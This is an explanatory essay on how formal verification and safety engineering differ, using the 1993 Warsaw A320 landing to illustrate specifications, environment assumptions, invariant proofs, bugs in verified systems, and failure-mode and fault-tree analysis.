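# Formal verification and safety engineering: why the two fields grew apart and what each can learn from the other

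## What the two fields are and where they came from

Formal verification and safety engineering both aim to give people confidence in machines that could hurt someone. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a program or design has a stated property. It is part of formal methods, the mathematical notations and tools that engineers use to specify, design and verify systems. Safety engineering covers the whole system, including its machinery, operators and surroundings. Safety engineers look for ways the system could do harm, remove or control them, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both fields took shape in the decades after the Second World War. A system can do well by one field's standards and badly by the other's, as an aircraft accident in 1993 illustrates.

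### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, came in to land at Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. Pilots who expect windshear often fly the approach faster, to have airspeed in reserve. If the windshear never comes, the extra lift keeps the aircraft buoyant over the runway, according to the annotated *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*. The crew of Flight 2904 added about 20 knots and lowered the right wing to counter a crosswind. The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), puts the tailwind at touchdown at 18 knots, against a limit of 10.

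The right main wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left main wheels followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the crew pressed the brakes and selected full reverse thrust, without effect. The braking devices began to work only when the left wheels were down, with 1,275 metres of wet runway left. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots, struck an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Two of the 70 people aboard died, the training captain and a passenger.

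The delay came from the rules that governed the braking devices. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift, and thrust reversers turn engine exhaust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the designers locked them until the aircraft's sensors indicated a landing:

- The ground spoilers could extend if the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
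- The thrust reversers could deploy only if both struts were compressed.
- The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which depended on how fast the wheels were turning compared with a computed reference speed.

The crew had no means of overriding the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled the landing to find out why the conditions stayed false for so long. Leyman, an aeronautical engineer, had to estimate some of the aircraft's parameters, but his model closely reproduces the recorded stopping performance. At 152 knots, roughly the speed of first contact, the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes and the wheels only 7.3, less than the 12.6 needed to compress both struts. He estimated that the sequence would have started about four seconds late even with the wings level. The wheel-speed condition did not help, because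 lightly loaded and worn tyres on a flooded runway ride up on the water and do not spin. The designers had joined the two conditions with an "or", so either was enough to start the sequence, but too little weight on the wheels could keep both false.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and added that design features of the aircraft had also affected what the crew could do. Leyman calculated that the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres to stop, on a runway 2,800 metres long. If one main gear and the nose gear had been enough to trigger the devices, as on the later A330 and A340, it would have needed 2,745 metres with everything else unchanged. (He also gives 2,510 metres for this change, but in his table that figure also assumes a runway without aquaplaning.) If the crew had kept to Lufthansa's own limits for speed and tailwind, with the wings level, it would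 have needed 2,225 metres. Either change would have let the aircraft stop on the runway, though the first would have left only 55 metres to spare, which supports Leyman's view that it was unprofitable to look for a single cause.

### The interlock

The braking logic reduces to a small interlock, a rule that permits the braking devices only when the aircraft is sensed to be on the ground:

- *Sensed ground* is true when both struts are compressed, or when the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots. Otherwise it is false.
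- The braking devices may deploy when *sensed ground* is true, and may not when it is false.

This version leaves out the stricter rule for the reversers and the separate rule for the wheel brakes, but it keeps the feature that mattered at Warsaw. These two lines are a specification, a precise statement of required behaviour that someone can check a program against. Neither line refers to whether the aircraft is actually on the ground. The designers assumed that *sensed ground* is true when the aircraft has landed and false when it has not. An assumption like this, about the world outside the software, is called an environment assumption.

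In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin recommends that a specification use separate names for a condition in the system's surroundings and the sensed value that represents it. The A320's operating manual had the ground spoilers extending at main-gear "touch down", without distinguishing the actual touchdown from the sensed one. Separating them gives four possible situations, because the aircraft may or may not have touched down and, in either case, the system may or may not sense a touchdown.

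| The aircraft is | Sensed ground | The interlock | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the air | false | blocks the devices | protection works as intended |
| in the air | true | permits the devices | the crew could deploy reverse thrust in flight |
| on the ground | true | permits the devices | normal braking |
| on the ground | false | blocks the devices | the crew cannot brake properly, as at Warsaw |

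A program that implements the interlock meets its specification in all four rows. Software engineers tend to tell the story this way too. According to the textbook *Software Engineering* (the passage is online as O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*), the inquiry showed that the braking software had operated as specified. The commission did not use those words, but it found the aircraft serviceable, and in its account the spoilers and reversers activated as soon as their conditions were met.

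### Formal verification: programs correct by proof

The people who first tried to prove programs correct were mostly programmers with scientific training who had worked on programming languages. In *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods*, the historian Haigh traces much of this community to Algol, a language an international group developed in the late 1950s and the 1960s. Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and Peter Naur all belonged to the group. By 1968 it was breaking up over the language's next version, and Dijkstra in particular had come to care more about creating programs reliably than about how to express them.

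At a 1968 NATO conference in Garmisch, participants kept returning to IBM's difficulties with two large software projects, the OS/360 operating system and a time-sharing system called TSS, which reportedly occupied a thousand programmers before the company cancelled it. Historians often date the "software crisis" to this meeting. Haigh found the phrase only once in its proceedings and four times in Dijkstra's 1972 Turing Award lecture. He thinks Dijkstra meant the gap between theory and how companies built their systems. Some of those at Garmisch hoped to close that gap by giving programming a mathematical foundation.

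In 1967 the American computer scientist Robert Floyd showed how to attach logical statements to points in a flowchart and prove that each one holds whenever the program reaches it. Hoare turned the idea into axioms and rules for program text in 1969. Proof was appealing because it covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones someone tested. Dijkstra argued that testing could reveal errors but never show that none remained.

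In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently developed model checking, which removed much of the labour of proofs by hand for systems with a limited number of states. A computer explores every state that a model can reach and looks for one that violates the required property. The interlock is a trivial case with four true-or-false inputs, one for each strut and one for the wheels on each side, so a complete check covers 16 combinations.

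All of this presupposes a specification, and some practitioners came to value the specification more than the proof. Haigh learned a notation called VDM as a student at Manchester in the early 1990s, and he remembers writing many specifications and proving almost nothing. He learned that a specification describes to people what a program should change, while the program is a set of instructions to a computer for how to do it, and that any number of programs can satisfy the same specification. Ladkin worked in a similar spirit on the A320. He had not yet verified any software when he redrew the manual's account of the braking system as diagrams with an exact logical meaning. This exposed ambiguous English, several terms for one quantity, confusion between a lever's position and the act of moving it, and in one place incorrect mathematics.

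### Safety engineering: hazards before accidents

Safety engineering began as a response to accidents. This account relies mainly on Leveson's *Safety III* (2020). Leveson, an MIT engineer with forty years in the field, wrote this history to rebut a rival account of what safety engineers do, so it favours the American defence tradition in which she works. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. Investigators blamed most of the losses on pilots. Many aeronautical engineers doubted this and argued that designers should build safety into an aircraft, as they do performance and structural strength.

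Ballistic missiles strengthened their case because accidents could not be blamed on a pilot. On the early programmes each designer and manager was responsible for the safety of his own part, and problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until late. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The Air Force had planned to keep the missile for at least ten years, but repairs would have cost so much that it retired the fleet after less than two. Until then the usual practice had been to fly the machine, investigate the crash and correct the cause, an approach known as "fly-fix-fly". The Department of Defense could not accept learning from accidents when missiles carried nuclear warheads, and in 1966 it required a system safety programme on every development contract.

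The engineers also needed techniques for finding problems in advance. They already had failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military had set out in a 1949 procedure. Engineers using it list the ways each component can fail and trace how each failure would affect the system. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories working on the launch controls of the Minuteman missile developed the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it.

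The chemical industry separately developed its own method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in the mid-1960s. Its plants had grown quickly after the war, and operators could no longer rely on learning from small mishaps. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant's design item by item and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the intended conditions, asking what could cause each deviation and what would follow from it.

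The American military codified its approach in MIL-STD-882, which has defined safety since 1969 as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury", occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Safety engineers direct most of their effort at such conditions, called hazards, which are system states that lead to harm when the surroundings are unfavourable. They do so because a designer has far more control over the state of the machine than over the weather. At Warsaw the hazard was an aircraft on the runway that could not slow down in time. Warsaw's other runway was 3,690 metres long, and an aircraft with the same nine-second delay and stopping distance would have stopped before the end of it, making the event an incident rather than an accident.

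### Correctness, reliability and safety

Correctness is a relation between a program and its specification. The program for the interlock is correct if it permits the braking devices in exactly the cases that the two lines allow. Correctness has no degrees, so a program that treated a wheel speed of exactly 72 knots as fast enough would be incorrect, even if no landing ever exposed the difference.

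Reliability concerns performance over time, and engineers usually express it as a probability. In Leveson's definition, a failure occurs when a component or system does not perform its specified function for a specified time under specified conditions. A reliable component or system seldom fails. The program with the error at 72 knots could be extremely reliable in this sense, while a correct program would be unreliable if it ran on a computer with a bad power supply.

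Correctness and reliability are judged against the specification, whereas safety is judged by harm. The interlock could therefore be correct and reliable on the night of the accident and still contribute to an unsafe landing. A fault could also have made this landing safer. If the sensor on the left strut had jammed so that it always indicated a compressed strut, the simplified interlock would have registered both struts as compressed when the right wheels touched down, and the braking devices would have been available nine seconds earlier. But on every other trip, the right strut's sensor would have been the only one protecting against reverse thrust in flight, so no airline would want to keep the fault. The interlock has to control two hazards, late braking on landing and reverse thrust in flight, and a change that reduces one tends to increase the other.

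Leveson uses Warsaw to argue that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, and that safety is therefore a property of the whole system. The accident supports her argument, although the crew were outside the operating limits for wind. The strongest evidence is a difference between the Airbus and Lufthansa manuals. Leyman calculated that the braking logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots when they expected windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual let them add 20, which left a margin of 3 that gusts alone could use up in such weather. Flight 2904 was 29 knots above the normal approach speed as it descended through 50 feet, shortly after crossing the start of the runway. A proof about the interlock's program would not have revealed the difference between the manuals, because neither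 figure appears in the specification.

A certificate does not settle the question either. Certification means that a regulator or an independent assessor accepts that a system meets the required safety standards, and the aircraft at Warsaw had held a valid certificate of airworthiness since 1990. Regulators can tighten what they accept, and they did so here. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. In August 1996 a French airworthiness directive, GSAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), required a different change on A320s and A321s that lacked it, to reduce possible delays in automatic braking. Earlier that year, Leyman had heard of new Airbus logic that removes part of the wing's lift immediately on touchdown. With less lift, the wheels carry more weight, so the struts compress sooner and *sensed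 ground* becomes true closer to the actual moment of landing.

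## What a formal proof establishes

Engineers could have proved the interlock's program correct before the Warsaw landing, and the accident would not have invalidated the proof. The proof's usefulness would have depended on which property they chose to prove.

### The properties engineers verify

The word "verified" means little until someone names the property. Ladkin, in *The Use of Formal Methods*, lists 26 tasks in software development for which mature mathematical methods exist, and he wants assessors to ask which of them a developer has actually done. The properties that engineers most often prove are these, with examples from an imagined program for the interlock:

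| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of run-time errors | The program never attempts an operation with no valid result | Averaging the wheel speeds never divides by zero |
| Precondition and postcondition | If the first holds when a routine starts, the second holds when it finishes | Given at least one wheel speed, the routine returns the highest |
| Invariant | A statement holds in every state the program can reach | The braking devices are never out while *sensed ground* is false |
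| Functional correctness | The program does exactly what the specification requires for every permitted input | The lock opens for the 7 combinations of sensor inputs, out of 16, that count as ground, and for no others |
| Deadlock freedom | No group of processes ends up waiting for one another for ever | The routine that reads the sensors and the one that sets the lock never block each other |
| Timing bound | A task always finishes within a stated time | The lock responds within 50 milliseconds of a new reading |

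Few projects prove all of these. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (Chapman, Dross and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions, known as contracts, into the code. An analyser turns them into logical formulas, and automatic provers try to prove each one. The developers of SPARK recommend proving at least the absence of run-time errors by default, because it takes relatively little extra work. iFACTS, a set of tools for British air traffic controllers, reached that level with more than 200,000 lines of code and 120,000 formulas. Proving full functional correctness takes much more work. For one library of search trees, the programmers wrote contracts twice the size of the code, and then five times as much code again to guide the provers.

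Timing bounds need a separate analysis because they depend on the processor. Researchers calculated worst-case times for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, on an older Arm processor. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), the analysis became outdated when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and the researchers have only recently redone it for another type of processor.

### Safety and liveness

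In 1977 the American computer scientist Leslie Lamport divided the properties of programs into two kinds. A safety property means that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made this exact in 1985. They treated a property as a set of permitted runs, where a run is an endless sequence of states:

- In a safety property, every run that breaks the property does so at some definite point, and no continuation from that point can repair it.
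- In a liveness property, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite observation can refute it.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. Engineers usually prove safety with an invariant, and liveness by finding a quantity that keeps shrinking until the good event occurs.

For the interlock, "the devices are never out while *sensed ground* is false" is a safety property, and "after a landing, the devices eventually become available" is a liveness property. Both held at Warsaw, where the devices did eventually become available, but the crew needed them by a deadline. A deadline such as "within one second of touchdown" is also a safety property in the logical sense, because an observer with a stopwatch could identify the moment when it failed.

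So a program can satisfy a safety property and still contribute to an accident, because the "bad thing" is whatever whoever specified the property chose to write down. A lock that never opened would satisfy the interlock's safety property. Breaking a safety property does not always cause harm either. At Warsaw, releasing the spoilers early would have broken the property but helped the crew. In *Static Analysis*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jackson (2014) was careful to describe invariants as "safety properties in the sense of 'not liveness'".

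### Proving an invariant of the interlock

A proof by induction needs a system that changes over time. Suppose, then, that the program controls a lock, which is open or closed, and that the braking devices are either stowed or out. The aircraft starts in the air with *sensed ground* false, the lock closed and the devices stowed. After that, three kinds of step can occur, in any order and any number of times:

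1. Read: the program takes new readings from the sensors and works out *sensed ground*. If it is true, the program opens the lock. If it is false, the program closes the lock and stows the devices.
2. Deploy: the crew select the devices. They come out if the lock is open, and otherwise nothing happens.
3. Stow: the crew put the devices away.

The aim is to prove statement A: if the devices are out, *sensed ground* is true. An induction shows that A holds at the start, and that if it holds before a step it also holds after it. The first attempt fails at Deploy. Imagine a state with the lock open, the devices stowed and *sensed ground* false. Statement A holds there, because the devices are not out, but a single Deploy step would break it. The program never gets into that state, but A alone does not exclude it. The usual remedy is to prove something stronger, so we add statement B: if the lock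 is open, *sensed ground* is true. Now the proof goes through:

- At the start the devices are stowed and the lock is closed, so neither statement has anything to rule out, and both hold.
- After a Read step, *sensed ground* is either true or false. If it is true, both statements hold whatever the lock and devices are doing. If it is false, the program has closed the lock and stowed the devices, so both hold as they did at the start.
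- A Deploy step brings the devices out only if the lock is open. By B, *sensed ground* was then true before the step. The step changes neither the readings nor the lock, so A and B both hold afterwards.
- After a Stow step the devices are stowed, so A holds. The lock and the readings are as before, so B still holds.

A and B therefore hold after any number of steps, for any sequence of readings and any crew behaviour. The model has 64 states (four sensor inputs, the lock and the devices), of which the program can reach 23. A model checker would establish the same result by visiting those 23. Induction also works when the number of states is unlimited, and SPARK's analyser uses it for loops, proving that an invariant holds on the first pass and then that each pass preserves it. Chapman and colleagues find the second part typically harder, as it was here.

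### The premise that failed at Warsaw

The proof does not mention the runway or the weather. In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who both worked on how engineers should write requirements, published a scheme that gives such facts a place. In the letters now common, it has three parts:

- R, the requirement, is what people want to be true in the world. Here, the devices can deploy if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.
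- S, the specification, is how the machine must behave. Here, the devices can deploy if and only if *sensed ground* is true.
- W stands for the environment assumptions, also called domain assumptions. Here, *sensed ground* is true if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.

The developer must show that W and S together entail R, written W, S ⊢ R. The proof for the interlock takes one line, because S links the devices to *sensed ground* and W links *sensed ground* to the actual ground.

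At Warsaw the entailment was valid and S was true, but R was false for nine seconds, so W must have been false. The part of W that failed was the assumption that the sensors indicate ground whenever the aircraft has landed. The other part held, since the sensors never indicated ground while the aircraft was flying. The induction above shows only that the program meets its part of S, so the failure of W does not affect it.

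W therefore needs its own evidence, and logic can supply only a little of it. Chapman and colleagues cite two conditions from the computer scientist John Rushby. The assumptions must be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction, and they must describe the real environment faithfully. A prover can help check consistency, but checking the assumptions against the real environment requires physics, trials and people who know how the machine is used.

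Some researchers do include the physical world in the model. In the 2014 exchange, Alvery Grazebrook, an Airbus engineer giving his own opinion, said that engineers currently work out the safety properties informally and then prove that the controller satisfies them. Jackson replied that Event-B, a formal method, is meant to verify the controller and its surroundings together. But he thought that its treatment of the physical world could be criticized, and that the resulting models were still very far from a program anyone could run. Someone modeling the Warsaw landing would also have had to think of including the water.

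### Testing verified systems

A proof about a real program also depends on the compiler, the operating system and the proof tool working as the developers suppose, and on S being what they intended. Researchers have checked these premises by testing verified systems intensively.

Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Each program has only one correct meaning, so a disagreement shows that at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning.

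The team found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit the size of a number inside an instruction, but the next tool in the chain rejected the faulty output. The team also found a handful of crashes. It found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimise code, although every other compiler it tested had bugs there. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to part of the front end. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing with Csmith had found no wrong-code bugs in the development version.

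Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. The team read the code and built tools that repeated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors from the operating system. They found 16 bugs:

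- 11 were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system (8 in Verdi, 3 in Chapar).
- 2 were in specifications.
- 3 were in the verification tools.

They found none in the protocols, the intricate rules by which the computers reach agreement, although they spent more than eight months looking.

Many of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the environment, like the one at Warsaw. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the network would return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but its servers communicated over a connection that can lose or repeat messages. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. This is less surprising given that Verdi's and Chapar's developers had set out to prove only safety properties. A server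 that has stopped gives no wrong answers, so it can still satisfy those properties.

The other five bugs undermined the proofs themselves. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once. The program did ensure this, but when the team disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never thought the property they were proving included this requirement. IronFleet's build tool also had a bug that made it report any program as verified if the prover crashed, even one that asserted something false.

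For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users, and three verified prototypes are a small sample. Still, the pattern matches CompCert's. They attribute it to redundancy, since a mistake in verified code can survive only if a matching mistake in the specification or the tools happens to hide it.

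### The stated assumptions of seL4

The developers of seL4 have gone furthest in writing their premises down. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and it keeps other programs from interfering with one another. The first proof that seL4's code meets its specification took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following:

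- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or well behaved.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The developers know that this is false, because it leaves out timing.

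On some processors the compiler is missing from the list, because a further proof covers its output.

The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in its verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This record is the project's own, but the code is public and runs in military systems and mass-produced electric cars, so a serious defect would have had many chances to appear. The record applies only to verified configurations. According to Heiser, these still used a single processor core as of March 2026.

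The developers nevertheless run hundreds of tests on every change. Some of these exercise verified code, to check that the specification is what the developers intended. Heiser points out that no proof could replace these tests entirely, because people's expectations of a specification are informal.

### Bugs in verified software in 2026

AI agents now also write verified programs, and researchers still find bugs in the same places. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a researcher's tests of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof language Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The researcher fuzzed lean-zip, which means running it on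 huge numbers of random or malformed inputs, and found no memory errors in the verified code in 105 million runs. But a 156-byte file with a false size in its header could crash the archive reader, which nobody had verified. A similar file caused a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, on which every Lean program depends.

A proof can also succeed when the specification is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, with every required proof complete. In one encryption scheme, a routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs succeeded because the specification did not capture the standard, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

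Developers and critics can disagree about whether a bug of this kind counts against the verified code. In February, Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found bugs in the verified parts of libcrux, a cryptographic library from his company, Cryspen. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", disputed this. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later raised his count to 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, in the revised version of *Verification Theatre* (2026). Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal, and four were in specifications and proofs.

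An error in a specification does not invalidate the proof of the program, but that is little comfort to someone relying on the library. Bhargavan himself reports two specification errors in HACL*, an older verified library, over nine years of use. Bugs turned up more often in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, which sit beside 135,000 lines generated from verified source.

The seL4 developers thought their proof checker was very unlikely to make a mistake, and that still seems right for people checking their own honest work. The assumption is less safe when the proof comes from someone else. In July 2026 someone published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and both Lean's core checker and an independent one accepted it. Three days later a researcher traced it to a bug in the core, according to Openwall (2026). In September Trail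 of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a version of Lean accepting a bogus short proof of a true theorem. Fuzzing can also help find bugs in verification tools. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how it led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a verification tool for C, and exposed errors in commercial tools that chip designers use to approve their designs.

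### What testing cannot give

With all these exceptions, it is reasonable to ask whether a proof is worth the effort, especially since good testing often finds the same bugs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that verifying parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, uncovered a routine that returned some wrong bytes when a caller asked for output in several pieces. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a campaign that found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, only missing or incorrect safety notes, and credits Rust's existing tests with having caught such vulnerabilities earlier.

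The campaign did guarantee that, in each verified function, certain errors cannot occur on any input within the scope of the proof. Testing can guarantee this only when someone can try every case, as with the interlock's 16 combinations of sensor inputs. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. A proof covers them together, whereas testing them all at a billion per second would take around 10²² years.

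A formal proof also changes what remains to be checked. An undiscovered bug could be anywhere in a program that has passed its tests, but once a property is proved, any breach of it must come from a false assumption or a faulty tool. Any other problem must come from something the specification left out. For seL4, reviewers can concentrate on the specification and a short list of assumptions instead of 10,000 lines of code. The developers add that some of those assumptions will always concern the physical world, and people have to check them by other means.

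## What a hazard analysis establishes

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could do harm, their causes and the requirements that would control them. Safety engineers usually begin one before anybody writes a program, and they revise it as the design develops. They are trying to assure properties like these:

- No single failure is catastrophic.
- Dangerous failures happen less often than a stated target.
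- Parts that back each other up fail independently, so that one event does not disable them all.
- The system never gives a hazardous command or withholds a necessary one, even when every part is working.
- The remaining risk is acceptable. In Britain this usually means "as low as reasonably practicable", so that reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth.

Engineers need several methods to cover the list. The interlock from Warsaw is small enough to analyse with three of them: failure mode and effects analysis, a fault tree and STPA.

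### Severity

Engineers classify each hazard by how much harm it could do. For airliners, the scale in FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, pairs each class with a maximum probability:

| Class | Effect | Probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
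| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries outside the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

Reverse thrust in flight belongs in the catastrophic class. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people aboard died.

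Late braking is harder to classify, because on a long dry runway it might only alarm the passengers. The FAA asks engineers to consider bad weather and other aggravating circumstances that they expect to occur together. It also counts two deaths as "multiple", so the Warsaw accident is catastrophic on its scale. A cautious analyst would put both of the interlock's hazards in the most severe class.

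The FAA no longer uses this kind of classification for some brake failures, because the outcome depends on too many circumstances. A separate rule instead says that no single failure may more than double the normal braking distance. A brake failure that also affects the ground spoilers still needs the full analysis.

### Failure modes of the interlock

An engineer doing a failure mode and effects analysis takes one component at a time. Part of the result for the interlock might look like this:

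| Failure | Effect in flight | Effect on landing |
|---|---|---|
| Left strut's sensor sticks at "compressed" | Only the right strut's sensor now keeps the strut condition false | Devices may become available early |
| Left strut's sensor sticks at "not compressed" | None | Devices wait for the wheels on both sides to pass 72 knots |
| Left wheel-speed sensor reads zero | None | Devices wait for both struts |
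| Lock jams open | Devices can come out | None |
| Lock jams closed | None | Devices stay locked |

The fourth row shows a serious flaw in the design, because one jammed lock is enough to allow reverse thrust in flight. A second lock would address this if both had to open before the devices could move, but then either lock could jam closed and make the devices unusable on landing. Real aircraft reduce that risk by dividing the work among several spoilers and reversers.

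This method works well for single failures if someone thinks of them. The FAA warns that analysts typically list only the dominant ways a component can fail, and might overlook others, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats a monitor. Analysts also can't go through a modern microchip part by part, so they list the ways its functions could go wrong instead. Combinations of failures need another method.

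### A fault tree for the interlock

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event, here "the locks are open in flight". With two locks, any of these would be enough to cause it:

- Both strut sensors wrongly indicate compression.
- Both wheel-speed sensors wrongly read above 72 knots.
- Both locks have jammed open.

Each line is a minimal cut set, a combination of causes that is sufficient for the top event but would not be if any one of them were removed. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure. Engineers draw many fault trees by hand, though model checkers can generate some.

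To calculate the probability of the top event, suppose that each sensor fails in the dangerous direction once in 100,000 hours and each lock once in 10 million. These numbers are only illustrative. A flight lasts two hours, and mechanics test every part before it. The probability that a given sensor fails during the flight is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and for a lock it is 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the parts fail independently, the probabilities within a cut set multiply:

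| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Both strut sensors | (2 × 10⁻⁵)² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Both wheel-speed sensors | (2 × 10⁻⁵)² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Both locks | (2 × 10⁻⁷)² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Total | | about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Dividing by two hours gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the target for a catastrophic event. With only one lock, the rate would have been about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high.

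The calculation pessimistically assumes that someone always selects the devices in flight, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew error. It leaves out the possibility that the program opens both locks by mistake. Engineers have no failure rate for a design mistake, so the FAA has them rely on disciplined development and checking instead. The induction proof in the previous section would help here, because it rules out a program that opens the lock while *sensed ground* is false.

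The result is also very sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose mechanics tested the left strut's sensor only every 1,000 hours. Just before a test, the probability that it had failed unnoticed would be about 1 in 100. The top event would then have a probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or about half that averaged over the whole interval. Until recently, American regulations did not prevent an aircraft with a hidden failure like this one from being certified. The FAA's new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), limits pairs of failures that are catastrophic together if one of them may stay hidden for more than one flight. Under the accompanying guidance, the probability of the hidden failure should not exceed 1 in 1,000, so this interlock would not pass.

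The assumption that the sensors fail independently matters just as much. If one in every hundred strut-sensor failures came from a shared cause, such as contaminated fluid or a calibration error, both sensors would fail together about once in 10 million hours. That is 500 times the rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour that the tree gives for the pair. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of shared causes, including parts installed close together, outside events such as a burst tyre, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

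### A tree for the Warsaw landing

In the tree for "the devices stay locked after landing", *sensed ground* is false when at least one strut reads uncompressed and the wheels on at least one side read slow. Leaving aside jammed locks, this gives four cut sets, each with one strut sensor and one wheel-speed sensor. With the same failure rates, the total is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. For a failure that matters only during landing, the FAA has engineers treat the figure per flight as a figure per hour, and it can accept up to three times the target, so the interlock would pass by this calculation.

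But at Warsaw both conditions were correctly false for nine seconds, until the left wheels touched down. Each depended on both sets of wheels pressing on the runway, though the two looked like alternatives. "Left wheels not yet on the runway" is therefore a cut set with one member, and it involves no failure.

The method allows an analyst to include this event. A fault tree can contain normal events as well as failures, and the FAA, in its current guidance, tells engineers to consider how a working system responds to unusual external conditions. But someone has to think of the event, and an analyst who builds the tree from a list of component failures probably will not.

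Weather also makes independence doubtful. In one set of figures that the FAA accepts, 3 in 1,000 flights have a tailwind above 10 knots during take-off and landing, and 3 in 1,000 have a crosswind above 20 knots. If the two were independent, both would occur on about one flight in 110,000, but a storm front can easily bring both at once.

### The four steps of STPA

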